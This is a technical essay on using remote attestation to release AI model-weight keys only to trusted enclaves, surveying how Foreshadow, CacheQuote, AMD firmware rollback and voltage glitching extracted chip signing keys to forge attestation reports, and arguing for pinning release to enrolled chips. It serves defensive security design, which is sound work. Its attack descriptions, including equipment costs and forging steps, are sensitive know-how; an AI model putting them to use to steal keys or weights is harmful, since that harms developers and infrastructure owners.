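# Forged attestation from extracted chip keys, and limiting weight-key release to enrolled chips

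## How attestation controls the release of a weight key

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party which software it has loaded, using a signature made in its own hardware. Companies that rent servers use it to keep their data private from the servers' operators. AI developers use it more narrowly, to decide whether a given machine may have the key to a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

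A developer that wants to serve customers in another country might put a copy of its model in a data centre there, on servers that another company, the host, operates and has in its physical custody. The developer encrypts the weight files before shipping them, which protects them in storage, but running the model normally requires decrypting them. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rules them out as too immature for AI at this scale. The developer therefore has to send the weight key, which decrypts the stored weights, to a machine in the host's racks without the host reading it.

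Chip makers address this with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area that the server's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter. Intel's SGX puts such an area, called an enclave, around part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP put it around a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a similar protected mode. The host still controls everything outside the TEE. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), the host of an AMD server can read and write any region of physical memory, pause or copy the virtual machine, and control every device it communicates with. If the host reads the TEE's memory, it should see ciphertext. The host can also switch the machine off, and chip makers don't claim to prevent this.

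### One release from start to finish

Before the host switches anything on, the developer builds a software image that will load the weights and calculates the fingerprint that the chip will compute for it. The image must contain no secrets, because the host gets a copy and can inspect its contents. Every build must be identical byte for byte, because even a timestamp that the compiler leaves in a binary changes the fingerprint.

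The expected fingerprint then goes to the key broker, the service that checks reports and decides whether to release a key. The host's own key-management service is the most convenient choice for developers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider with access to that service could bypass its policies and decrypt the weights directly, without attacking any chip. In this example, the developer runs the broker on its own premises instead.

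Now the host launches the image. On AMD's processors a small separate computer on the same chip, the secure processor, loads the initial memory page by page and keeps a running hash D. For each page it computes

D(new) = SHA-384( D(old), SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, permissions )

and the last value of D is the measurement, the hash that identifies the loaded code and its configuration. Since each step takes in the one before, a changed byte anywhere gives a different measurement, and so does loading the same pages in another order. In a typical launch it covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the first small file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's initial state. It does not cover anything the machine loads afterwards, unless the measured software itself checks what it loads.

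Once running, the software in the TEE generates a new public and private key pair. The private key never leaves protected memory. The broker sends the software a nonce, a newly chosen random number. The software hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks the chip for an attestation report that includes the hash. AMD's report format reserves 64 bytes for such data. The request reaches the secure processor through an encrypted channel, so the host cannot substitute its own key on the way.

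The secure processor fills in the rest of the report (the measurement, the firmware versions, some settings, and usually an identifier for the chip) and signs it. AMD derives the signing key from secrets fused into the silicon during manufacture, so it differs from chip to chip. On Intel machines, a key that Intel certifies for the machine signs a second key, which signs the reports. For key release the two arrangements are equivalent, because in both, everything the broker believes about the machine depends on a secret inside it, the platform key.

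The report, the public key and the vendor's certificates go to the broker, which runs its checks:

- **Signature.** The broker verifies the signature against the public half of the signing key. A pass shows that someone with the private half signed exactly these bytes.
- **Certificate chain.** AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the individual chip. A pass shows that AMD made a chip to which this signing key belongs. Asad and colleagues advise brokers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, since a network attacker could otherwise supply a false one, and to consult AMD's list of revoked certificates.
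- **Security version.** This number tells the broker how up to date the platform's firmware and microcode are, and the broker refuses anything below a minimum. AMD feeds the version into the derivation of the signing key, so a chip on old firmware signs with a different key and, if the derivation holds, the host cannot pass the old firmware off as new.
- **Measurement.** The broker compares it with the value the developer worked out in advance, and checks that the TEE did not start in debug mode, which would let the host look inside. A match shows which code started. It does not show that the code is any good: a loader with a hole in it has a perfectly valid measurement, and for that reason a developer has to strike old, flawed versions off the approved list.
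- **Freshness and binding.** The broker recomputes the hash of its nonce and the public key it received. A match rules out an old, recorded report, and ties the public key to the software that the report describes.

Real deployments add to this list. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, written for models running on somebody else's machines, the software collects evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, all tied to the same nonce. The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU states. Phala's *Attestation Integration* documents a key service that, on Google's cloud, also requires a report from a virtual security module that Google manages. That report must contain a hash of the Intel report, so that the two cannot come from different places.

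If everything passes, the broker encrypts the weight key to the public key from the report and sends it back. The message travels over the host's network, but the host cannot decrypt it. Software inside the TEE decrypts the weight key, then the weights, and the model starts answering requests. Some designs add another check before releasing the key. In the preferred arrangement of *C8s* (2026), an architecture for running protected workloads under the container manager Kubernetes, a service run by the customer holds the secret, receives each report, and can refuse any release.

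### What the checks leave open

The broker learns from all this what code is running and on what make of chip, but not where the chip is. A server in a guarded hall and the same model on a workbench produce the same kind of report, and both pass. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines boot with. The engineer could start that firmware in a basement lab and get an Intel report that looks just like one from a Google data centre, because nothing in the report ties the hardware to Google's premises.

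The checks also don't show who holds the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states that existing attestation cannot establish which organisation manages a computer. Most reports come with a chip identity, an identifier unique to one processor or platform, which a broker could look up in a register of known machines. But the standard checks don't include that lookup, and the broker can't tell whose chip it is from the identifier unless someone trustworthy has recorded it.

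The most important gap is that no check can show whether someone has copied the platform key. A signature is valid whether the secure processor or a laptop computed it, so a thief with a copied key can write the report instead of requesting it. The thief fills in the approved measurement, which isn't secret, and a security version that the stolen key supports. A key tied to one firmware version supports only that version, while the underlying chip secret supports any version. The thief also copies in the broker's nonce, which is sent in the open, and adds a public key whose private half the thief has. The certificate chain is genuine because the vendor did certify the copied key.

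The broker's checks on the measurement, version and nonce are useful only if a genuine chip filled in those fields. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can sign a report with any contents, so adding fields or stricter rules would not stop them. Revoking the chip's certificate helps, but the vendor must first learn of the theft, and reports signed with a copied key look the same as reports signed by the chip.

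Pattern Labs and Anthropic address this by requiring the service provider to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, for instance by leaking its private key. That is reasonable when the developer is worried about an outsider or a rogue employee. In the example here, however, the service provider is the party under suspicion, so its guarantee offers little assurance.

### Physical attackers and memory encryption

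Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise protection against physical attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* how they extracted Intel's keys with a device wired between processor and memory. They made the attack public on 28 October 2025, and Intel and AMD published replies the same day. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD shipped fixes for that one in December 2025. Customers cannot count on such fixes. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that data-centre staff cannot see weights "through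 normal platform control" but lists physical attack among the things the design does not cover.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. The customer fears a hacked hypervisor or a nosy administrator, and the provider's guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the memory sockets. But Asad and colleagues note that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, and SEV-SNP's threat model distrusts it as the hypervisor's operator while trusting it with the hardware. The guards therefore offer no protection if the host itself wants the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which concerns certifying private software without disclosing it, recommends leaving the hardware with a neutral third party that has no motive to attack either side, and suggests the big cloud providers. This is good advice where it can be followed, but a developer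 who needs capacity in a particular country may have only a few hosts to choose from and may not know how neutral they are.

Physical access makes such a difference because of how these chips encrypt memory. Data is unencrypted inside the processor package. The processor encrypts it on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Current server chips do this deterministically, so with the same key, the same 16 bytes written to the same address always give the same ciphertext. Someone who steals a memory module and sees its contents once learns very little, but someone who watches the traffic for a while can notice repeats and build a dictionary for each address of which ciphertext stands for which value. If a location only ever holds a yes or a no, its dictionary needs just two entries.

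Intel (2026) rates its memory encryption as giving "partial" confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back old memory contents. It notes that confidentiality holds only against attackers who see the ciphertext once. Software can reduce the problem by mixing fresh random values into sensitive data at every write, which uses some extra memory. But the broker cannot control how the vendor's signing code does its arithmetic.

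### Reading one machine, or stealing its signing key

A host that opens the case can do two quite different kinds of harm.

A host can steal the weight key from a real TEE even when every field of the attestation report is true. The approved loader is running and the broker has correctly sent the key, but the host recovers it, or a secret that leads to it, from the memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues did the equivalent to Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines all share one master key inside their enclaves. They already had a stolen Intel key and could have used it to get a false machine admitted. Instead, they read one node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Model weights are similarly exposed because every server running the model has the same ones, so an attacker needs to succeed against only one server.

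The host can instead steal the platform key. It then needs no protected machine, because any computer can use the key to present reports that pass. For a single model, the result may be no worse than reading the secret from a protected machine, since the weights are stolen either way. But reading works only on a machine that the broker has already accepted, while that machine is running, and the host must repeat it for each secret. A stolen platform key works against every developer whose broker accepts that type of chip, until someone revokes the certificate. The key can also come from a chip outside the data centre. The host could buy a second-hand server and take it apart in a workshop, and inspecting the machines in the data centre would reveal no tampering. A broker that accepts any genuine chip therefore depends on the least protected chip of that type anywhere in the world.

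Equipment that can read a machine's memory cannot always be used to forge its reports. Sakurai notes that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their report-signing keys in main memory, so an attacker who can read memory on those machines can also forge reports. AMD's secure processor does the signing itself. Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from AMD's newest server chips that belonged to software inside a virtual machine. Losing that key seriously harms the virtual machine's owner, but it does not let anyone sign reports in the chip's name.

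## 2018: Foreshadow and Intel's anonymous attestation keys

In August 2018, academic researchers announced that they had forged SGX attestation reports using only software running on an Intel machine, and that Intel's own verification service had approved the reports. One stolen key did unusually wide damage because SGX then signed its reports with a scheme designed to hide which chip had signed.

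### How an SGX machine got its signing key

*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes Intel's attestation design for early SGX. An enclave uses a processor instruction to produce a local report, which contains the enclave's measurement and an authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Only the processor and the enclave that will receive the report can derive that key, so the report convinces another enclave on the same machine but nobody outside it. To convince outsiders, Intel supplied a quoting enclave, which checks the local report and replaces the authentication code with a digital signature. Intel calls the signed result a quote.

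The platform key therefore sat in the memory of a program on the main processor. *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (Swami, 2017) explains where the key came from. Each SGX processor contains two secrets. Intel keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, and says that it keeps no copy of the other, the root seal key. Once the machine is in use, Intel's provisioning enclave uses a key derived from the root provisioning key to prove to Intel's servers that it is running on a genuine chip. The enclave then picks a random secret number, f, and Intel signs f without seeing it.

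The number f and Intel's signature on it together form the machine's private key for Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the signature scheme that SGX used. The provisioning enclave encrypts this key with a seal key, which the processor derives from the root seal key and gives only to enclaves signed by Intel. It saves the encrypted key to the ordinary disk, and the quoting enclave decrypts it when it needs to sign.

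EPID is a group signature scheme: one public key verifies signatures from a large number of different private keys. To sign, a machine chooses a number B, called the base, and computes

K = B^f

It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier of a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The proof shows that the signer holds some f that Intel has signed, and that it used the same f to compute K. The verifier learns that a member of the group signed, but nothing about which one.

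Outsiders could not check these signatures themselves. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) explains that Intel did not publish the group public keys and instead ran an attestation service, to which a verifier sent each quote for a verdict. The quoting enclave also encrypted the signature so that only this service could read it. A key broker therefore asked Intel instead of checking the signature and certificates itself. Swami objected that the broker then had to trust Intel's answer, and that Intel could help someone impersonate an enclave if it chose to or if a government compelled it.

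### Why Intel hid the signer

*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) began with a simpler scheme, in which every device has its own key pair and certificate. Brickell and Li, both Intel engineers, called this scheme easy to scale, and secure as long as the device protects its key. They rejected it because everyone who checked the certificate could recognise the device and track its owner. Their examples were consumer ones, such as a customer logging in to a bank or a film service sending a decryption key to a living-room player. In another, a diner shows an electronic driving licence at the same restaurant on two nights, and the restaurant should not be able to tell that it is the same licence.

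The first versions of SGX were aimed at personal computers, where it makes sense to stop a verifier from identifying the owner's machine. A developer that sends weights to a host's data centre wants to know which machine will receive them, and a rented server does not raise the same privacy concern.

Intel could recognise a chip while issuing its key because, as Swami showed, the process used a long-lived platform identifier. But Intel signed the chip's secret f without seeing it, so it could not match that identifier to the signatures the chip made later. The scheme was designed to keep anyone from linking a chip to its attestation reports.

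### CacheQuote: a leak that broke anonymity

Dall, De Micheli and colleagues (2018), in *CacheQuote*, found a way to connect them. For each signature, the quoting enclave did a calculation with a fresh random number, and the number of steps depended slightly on that number's length. The researchers counted the steps through the cache, the small, fast memory that holds a processor's recently used data. A program can tell which parts of the cache another program has just used by timing its own memory accesses. Each count gave a little information about f. After sorting the measurements by hand, the team could calculate all of f from fewer than 7,500 observed signatures.

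Anyone who knows a machine's f can check whether that machine produced a given EPID signature by computing B^f and comparing it with the K in the signature. This defeats the anonymity but does not allow forgery, because the private key also includes Intel's signature on f, which the attack did not recover. Dall and colleagues noted that only Intel could link the signatures, because only Intel could decrypt them, so the team had to modify the quoting enclave to test the attack. Their example of a victim was the messaging service Signal, which ran its contact lookup in enclaves and wanted to hide from Intel which servers provided it.

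### Foreshadow: the flaw

The Foreshadow attack extracted the entire attestation key. Two groups discovered the attack separately, reported it to Intel in January 2018, and published it together that August in *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018).

To save time, a processor lets instructions use a value from memory while it is still checking whether the program may read it, and discards their results if the check fails. The discarded instructions still leave traces in the cache, and a program can work out the value by timing its memory accesses. The Meltdown attack had used this to read the operating system's memory. It did not work on enclaves, because an outside program that tried to read enclave memory got a dummy value, and so did the instructions that ran before the check finished.

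Foreshadow bypassed the dummy value. The operating system, which SGX does not trust, maintains the tables that record where each page of memory is. If those tables marked an enclave page as absent, the processor abandoned the read before it substituted the dummy value. By then it had already looked for the data in L1, its fastest cache, and passed whatever it found to instructions it was running ahead of time. SGX's memory encryption did not prevent this, because data in L1 is unencrypted. Intel named the flaw L1 Terminal Fault.

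Careful programming inside the enclave did not prevent Foreshadow either. *SgxPectre Attacks*, published earlier in 2018, had described another way to extract Intel's keys, but that attack depended on particular patterns in the enclave's code, which a developer could in theory find and remove. Foreshadow worked whatever the code, and even when the enclave was not running, because an attacker in control of the operating system could bring the enclave's pages back into the cache. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) pointed out that specialists at Intel had written the company's own enclaves, which erased secrets from memory as soon as possible, and that nobody had found an obvious security flaw in them.

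### Which keys leaked, and what the researchers forged

The team extracted keys from two of Intel's enclaves. One was the launch enclave, which issued the tokens that SGX processors required before starting anyone else's enclave. With its key, the researchers started production enclaves without Intel's approval. The launch enclave also controlled which enclaves could obtain the provisioning key, so compromising it weakened Intel's process for recognising its own chips.

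The researchers also attacked the quoting enclave. They read its seal key out of the cache and used it to decrypt the file on disk that held the machine's complete EPID private key. They could then sign any measurement, and Intel's service approved the results. Their *Foreshadow* website describes convincing a remote party that a genuine enclave was running when the code was outside SGX and under their complete control.

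The Foreshadow researchers also forged local reports. A local report depends on a key that the receiving enclave can derive, so an attacker who can read that enclave's memory can read the key. This matters because the quoting enclave relies on local reports to decide what to sign.

Van Bulck and colleagues explained that someone with a stolen attestation key can intercept the encrypted channel to an enclave and read the secrets sent through it, without running the real enclave or knowing how it works. Their example was a user who sends the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet to what looks like a protected service. An attacker could read a weight key in the same way.

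The attack required no special equipment, and its basic form ran as an ordinary program without administrator rights. The version that could read an entire enclave at any time needed control of the operating system, which a host already has. Intel confirmed that all its Core processors with SGX, the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, had the flaw, while its Atom processors did not. The researchers thought a victim was unlikely to detect the attack afterwards, because it leaves no traces in typical log files.

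### Why one key affected millions of devices

Van Bulck and colleagues wrote in the summary of their 2018 paper that the extracted attestation keys "affect millions of devices". The number comes from the EPID group signature. An EPID group contained millions of machines, and a verifier who received a report learned only that one of them had signed it. Once one member's key was stolen, the verifier could not tell an honest machine's report from the thief's. Van Bulck and colleagues added that a thief could use the same key for any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it. They had not taken millions of keys, and a key from one computer does not expose the memory of another.

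If each chip has its own certificate, every report forged with a stolen key identifies the chip the key came from. The broker can reject that chip and keep trusting the rest, or it can accept only a few known chips from the start.

### What linkable signatures and revocation lists could do

EPID had two features that might have limited the damage, but both were designed for film companies and fit a model developer's problem badly.

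Normally a machine chooses a new random base B for each signature, so K is different every time. EPID also offered a linkable mode, in which the machine computes B from the verifier's name. The machine then always shows that verifier the same K, which serves as a pseudonym. Swami argued that SGX signatures were never truly unlinkable, because the first part of B always held the service provider's identifier. This seems too strong, because K changes whenever the rest of B does. Dall and colleagues also needed thousands of signatures and a cache leak to link reports, which would have been unnecessary if the reports were already linkable.

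Brickell and Li wanted the linkable mode for a server that releases decryption keys for films. Without it, a pirate who extracted one device's attestation key could use it to collect a thousand film keys. In linkable mode, the server can tell when requests come from the same device and release only one key to each. This limits losses when each key is worth little, but a developer whose servers all run the same model loses the whole model the first time a key is wrongly released.

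A developer could have used the pseudonym more strictly, for pinning, which means releasing a key only if the report comes from an enrolled chip. A chip is enrolled when the key owner, or someone the owner trusts, has checked the machine and recorded the chip's identity. The developer could inspect each server, have it produce a linkable report, and record its K. The broker would then refuse reports with any other K. A thief with a key from another computer has a different f and so a different K. The thief cannot fake an enrolled K, because the proof in the signature fails unless the signer knows the f behind it.

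This would have stopped a host that used a key from a second-hand machine, but it would have been awkward to operate. Intel replaced a machine's EPID key when its firmware changed, and the provisioning enclave picked a new random f each time. Every security update would therefore have given every server a new pseudonym, and the developer would have had to check and enrol the whole fleet again. After Foreshadow, it would have had to do this when it had most reason to doubt the machines. No manufacturer or cloud provider could confirm that a given K belonged to a given processor either, so nobody could publish a register of known machines for others to use.

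Intel could use EPID's revocation lists only after it found evidence that a key had been stolen. If Intel had a copy of the stolen key, it could put the key's f on one list, and verifiers would reject any signature in which K equalled B^f. Brickell and Li had in mind a key that was extracted and then published widely enough for the manufacturer to find it. If Intel had only a suspicious signature, it could put the signature's B and K on a second list. Every machine would then have to prove, each time it signed, that its own f had not produced any of the listed pairs. Swami noted that this second list could grow very long. When signatures are unlinkable, Intel can't tell whether ten bad signatures came from ten stolen keys or from one, so it has to list them all.

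Neither list helps against a careful thief. Brickell and Li accepted that a stolen key that is never used can probably never be revoked, and reasoned that an unused key does no harm. But a host that wants a model's weights needs to use its key only once. It can then run the model in private, so the result doesn't turn up on the internet as a cracked film key does. Any revocation would come after the weights had gone. The first list would still be useful then, because a stolen f, once known, also identifies the signatures made with it in the past. With Intel's help in decrypting the signatures, an investigation could find which earlier releases went to a thief.

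### Intel's repair and its limits

Operating-system updates could protect ordinary programs from the flaw but not SGX enclaves, because SGX assumes the operating system may be malicious. In their conference talk, Van Bulck and colleagues said the fix was new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, that empties the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. Users also had to turn off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share one core and its L1 cache. An operator who wants to read an enclave won't do either voluntarily, so these measures protect a remote customer only if attestation reveals which hosts haven't applied them.

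Attestation could do so because Intel, like AMD, tied each signing key to a firmware version. An updated machine proves its new version to Intel's servers when it obtains a new key, and that key then shows that the chip is genuine and has current protection. Verifiers can refuse signatures made with old keys, including stolen keys. This renewal is a strength of the design because Intel could restore trust in chips it had already sold.

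This remedy works only after Intel learns of a flaw, however. The public announcement came seven months after the first report to Intel, and the researchers could not rule out that someone else had found the flaw earlier. The new keys were as anonymous as the old ones, so another extraction would have the same effect. According to *CacheOut* (2020), related work extracted production EPID keys from a fully updated machine in 2020.

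The researchers wrote that Foreshadow "does not in any way undermine the architectural design of Intel SGX", in a passage reproduced by Anjuna, a company that makes SGX tools. The implementation flaw was repairable. But their talk also urged designers to avoid single points of failure, and the 2019 article called the SGX design brittle because a leak of memory contents led directly to forged attestation. Both judgements hold, because isolating code in an enclave can remain sound despite a serious processor bug, but an anonymous group key makes that bug a problem for every verifier.

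### Pinning needs a chip that identifies itself

A broker that releases keys only to enrolled chips needs a signature scheme in which each report identifies its chip, using an identity that lasts through firmware updates and that the manufacturer can confirm. This is close to the scheme Brickell and Li set aside in 2009. The loss of privacy matters to a laptop owner but hardly at all to a host renting out servers.

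Intel did move its server chips to such a scheme, in which the platform owner uses a lasting identifier to fetch certificates for each machine. But Intel's *Introduction* to the new system gives a different motive, which is that large companies wanted to run their own attestation services. Intel later gave a similar reason for dropping EPID from its newer Xeon Scalable processors, saying that data-centre customers wanted more control and less dependence on Intel's infrastructure. Intel shut down the EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025.

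## 2019 to 2021: AMD's secure processor, from firmware rollback to voltage glitching

Attestations from AMD's protected servers always identified the chip that signed them. Each processor had its own key and certificate, so a stolen key discredited one chip instead of a group of millions. AMD also kept the key out of the main processor, from which the Foreshadow attack had extracted Intel's. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin still extracted AMD's keys twice, in 2019 through a flaw in old firmware and in 2021 by disturbing a chip's power supply with about $42 worth of equipment. Between the two attacks, AMD redesigned the key so that a firmware update would make a stolen one useless, but the 2021 attack got around the redesign.

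### A second computer inside the processor

AMD's secure processor measures virtual machines and signs their reports. AMD introduced it in 2013 as the Platform Security Processor. It is an ARM core with its own memory, and it runs firmware that AMD supplies and signs. It creates the key that encrypts each virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor can send it commands but cannot read its memory, so a cache attack on the main cores cannot recover the attestation key.

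The firmware is easier to reach because it shares an ordinary flash chip on the motherboard with the server's start-up software, and the host can rewrite that chip. AMD relies on a chain of signature checks to keep altered firmware out. When the server powers on, the secure processor runs boot code that AMD built into the silicon and cannot change afterwards. The boot code loads AMD's public key from the flash chip and compares the key's hash with a value stored beside the code. If they match, the boot code uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of firmware, a small operating system, which then checks the program that manages protected virtual machines.

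Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, worked out where the attestation key came from on AMD's first generation of Epyc server processors. AMD burns 32 secret bytes into each chip's fuses, which can be set only once. The firmware derived the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) from those bytes alone. AMD signed the public half of the CEK, and anyone with the chip's identifier could download the certificate.

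Those processors supported SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. In SEV, the CEK signed an intermediate key rather than signing reports directly. The intermediate key signed a third key, which the customer used to open an encrypted channel to the secure processor. The secure processor sent the hash of the virtual machine's starting memory through that channel. If the hash was right, the customer sent back the key to the virtual machine's encrypted disk, and could send a weight key the same way. The whole process depended on the CEK, so the CEK was the platform key of these machines.

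The cloud provider could also sign the intermediate key with its own certificate authority to show that it owned the machine, an early form of ownership endorsement. An outsider with a stolen CEK would then have needed the provider's signature too, but a provider trying to cheat its own customer could sign any key.

### 2019: rolling back to flawed firmware

Buhren, Werling and Seifert found a flaw in how the secure processor's operating system checked signatures, which let them load their own firmware. The Israeli security firm CTS Labs had reported similar flaws in 2018, and AMD had already shipped fixes. But the boot code accepted any version of the operating system that AMD had signed with the same key, so an attacker could take a fully updated server, put an old version back on its flash chip, and exploit the flaw that the update had fixed. The attacker could write to the chip with a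 cheap hardware programmer or through the motherboard's own update mechanism, which on some boards also worked remotely.

The researchers used modified firmware to read the secure processor's memory and extract the CEK from three Epyc chips. To prove it, they signed their paper's title with one of the keys and published the signature, which anyone could verify using AMD's certificate.

AMD could not alter the boot code in chips it had already sold. It told the researchers that it could instead change a fuse setting so that the chip would require firmware signed with a different key, which would lock out the old versions. A year after the CTS Labs report, the researchers checked ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even if it had, a customer could not have verified that a particular host had applied the change.

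The CEK never changed, so a key extracted on flawed firmware stayed valid after any update, for as long as the chip existed. The customer could demand a minimum firmware version, but the firmware supplied the version number, and a thief with the CEK could report any number. AMD had no equivalent of the key renewal that let Intel recover from Foreshadow. The researchers gave AMD the three keys so that it could revoke their certificates, but every other first-generation chip remained open to the same extraction.

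The paper describes an unusual motive for a host to cheat, which is to save memory. Providers do this by finding identical pages in different customers' virtual machines and keeping one copy, but encryption prevents it because each virtual machine has its own key. A provider with one stolen CEK could charge customers for protection, run their virtual machines unprotected on any hardware, and save the memory. Customers would still send it their disk keys, because their checks of the certificates and the memory hash would succeed.

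Buhren, Werling and Seifert considered bug-free firmware unrealistic, so they proposed mixing the firmware's version numbers into the calculation of the CEK. Each version would then have its own key, and customers could refuse the keys of versions known to be flawed.

### The versioned key

AMD did something very similar in SEV-SNP, which reached the market with its third-generation Epyc processors in 2021. In its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD wrote that the earlier technologies had relied on the firmware's self-reported version number, and that the new check would be "cryptographically strong". The new signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), changes with the firmware's security versions. AMD's key server issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and versions.

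The calculation uses a hash function H, which is easy to compute forwards and which nobody knows how to reverse in practice. Suppose there were only four firmware versions. The chip's fuses give the root seed, which serves as the secret for version 4, and the boot code hashes it once for each step down:

s4 = root seed

s3 = H(s4)

s2 = H(s3)

s1 = H(s2)

The boot code reads the version number in the firmware's signed header, hashes the seed the required number of times, and passes only the result to the firmware. Version 2 firmware receives s2 and never has access to s3 or s4.

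Suppose version 2 has a flaw that lets an attacker steal s2. The attacker can hash s2 once to get s1, and can then sign as either version. Signing as version 3 requires s3, the number whose hash is s2, and finding it would require reversing the hash. So if AMD repairs the flaw in version 3 and brokers set their minimum to 3, the stolen secret won't work against them. Reinstalling the old firmware on the server only gives the attacker s2 again. But anyone who obtains s4 can compute the earlier secrets by repeated hashing and sign as any version from 1 to 4.

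Real security versions run from 0 to 255, so the secret for version v is the root seed hashed 255 − v times. A further hash and a standard key-generation procedure then turn that secret into the signing key.

AMD lets newer firmware compute older keys so that a host can report a lower version than it is running. Powell (2022) explains in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a set of AMD conference slides, that this allows customers to carry on if their checks don't yet recognise an update. A report therefore contains several version numbers. The reported version selects the signing key. The machine can no longer roll back below the committed version, which Powell suggests checking against the vulnerabilities the customer cares about. On a genuine machine the reported version is never higher than the committed one.

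Only the reported version is tied to the signature. Someone who has stolen s2 can produce a validly signed report with 2 as the reported version and 4 as the committed one. A broker that sets its minimum only on the committed version would accept it, so the minimum has to apply to the reported version as well.

The way AMD combines components creates another such trap. The key depends on the versions of the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode. Each component has its own hash chain, and AMD links the four. The secret from the first chain, after one extra hash with a fixed prefix, becomes the top of the second chain, and so on. Someone who steals the secret for an old boot loader can therefore compute the top of every later chain and produce a valid key for that boot loader with the newest possible microcode. The Berlin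 group noticed this when it reconstructed the scheme, but did not count it as a vulnerability, since a flawed boot loader already undermines everything it loads. That is right as long as the broker sets a minimum for each of the four version numbers, but a broker that checked only the microcode would accept the key.

The versioned key is a good defense against the 2019 attack, but it works only if the boot code always provides the secret that belongs to the firmware it is loading.

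### 2021: what a brief voltage drop made the boot code accept

The 2019 flaw existed only in Zen 1, the processor design of AMD's first Epyc generation. Researchers knew of no similar flaw in the later Zen 2 or Zen 3. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and Seifert (2021) looked for an attack that would work even if the firmware had no bugs.

Processors work reliably only within a certain range of voltages. If the supply voltage drops for an instant, a processor may skip an instruction or compute a wrong result and keep running. Voltage glitching means causing such faults deliberately. Most earlier examples involved small embedded chips, although other groups had recently used it against code inside Intel's SGX enclaves.

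The Berlin team used voltage glitching against one step of the start-up sequence, in which the boot code checks that the public key on the flash chip is AMD's. They replaced AMD's key with their own and signed their own firmware with the matching private key. Ordinarily the hashes of the two keys differ and the secure processor stops. When the voltage dropped at the right moment, the boot code accepted the researchers' key as AMD's and loaded their firmware, whose signature matched that key.

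Two features of the platform made this possible. The secure processor draws its power from a regulator on the motherboard, outside the processor package, where anyone with the case open can interfere with it. An attacker can also retry without penalty after a failed attempt by resetting the machine, about every three seconds, before any customer's software has started.

The equipment consisted of a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. The team tested one Epyc model from each of the three generations that then supported SEV. With tuned settings, about 0.20% of attempts succeeded on the Zen 1 chip, 0.17% on the Zen 2 chip and 0.13% on the Zen 3 chip. The paper gives an average wait of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The Zen 1 figures don't quite agree, since one success in about 500 attempts at three seconds each takes nearer 27 minutes, and the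 Zen 2 and Zen 3 rates rest on only six successes each. The team also warns that successes came unevenly, so the averages are a poor guide to the worst case. These uncertainties don't matter much to a host, which can leave the machine running overnight. Finding the settings for a new chip took longer, though the first success came within six hours on every chip, and the team had its Zen 3 system ready in under four hours.

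### Why the versioned key did not help

The researchers' firmware ran immediately after the boot code and copied out secrets. They recovered the CEK and chip identifier of each of the three processors. From the Zen 3 chip, the only one that supported SEV-SNP, they also obtained the secret behind the VCEK.

Whoever signs the firmware, normally AMD, writes its header, and the boot code reads the version number from that header. Once the boot code had accepted another signing key, the researchers could give their firmware the highest possible version number and obtain the secret at the top of the chain (s4 in the four-version example). They could then compute valid signing keys for every combination of versions, including versions AMD had not yet released.

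Raising a broker's minimum version therefore does not help. Buhren and Jacob (2021) pointed out in their Black Hat Europe slides that the glitch needs to work only once per chip. The attacker can then remove the equipment, restore the original firmware and keep the seed.

Buhren, Jacob and their co-authors traced the failure to the key derivation, which uses the version number in the firmware's header but not the firmware itself. That number describes the firmware only because AMD signs the two together. The researchers proposed mixing in a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker who got the boot code to load foreign firmware would then receive a secret specific to that firmware, and AMD would have no reason to issue a certificate for it. The researchers acknowledged that every update would then change the key, even one unrelated to security, and that a machine could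 no longer report an older version for its customers' convenience.

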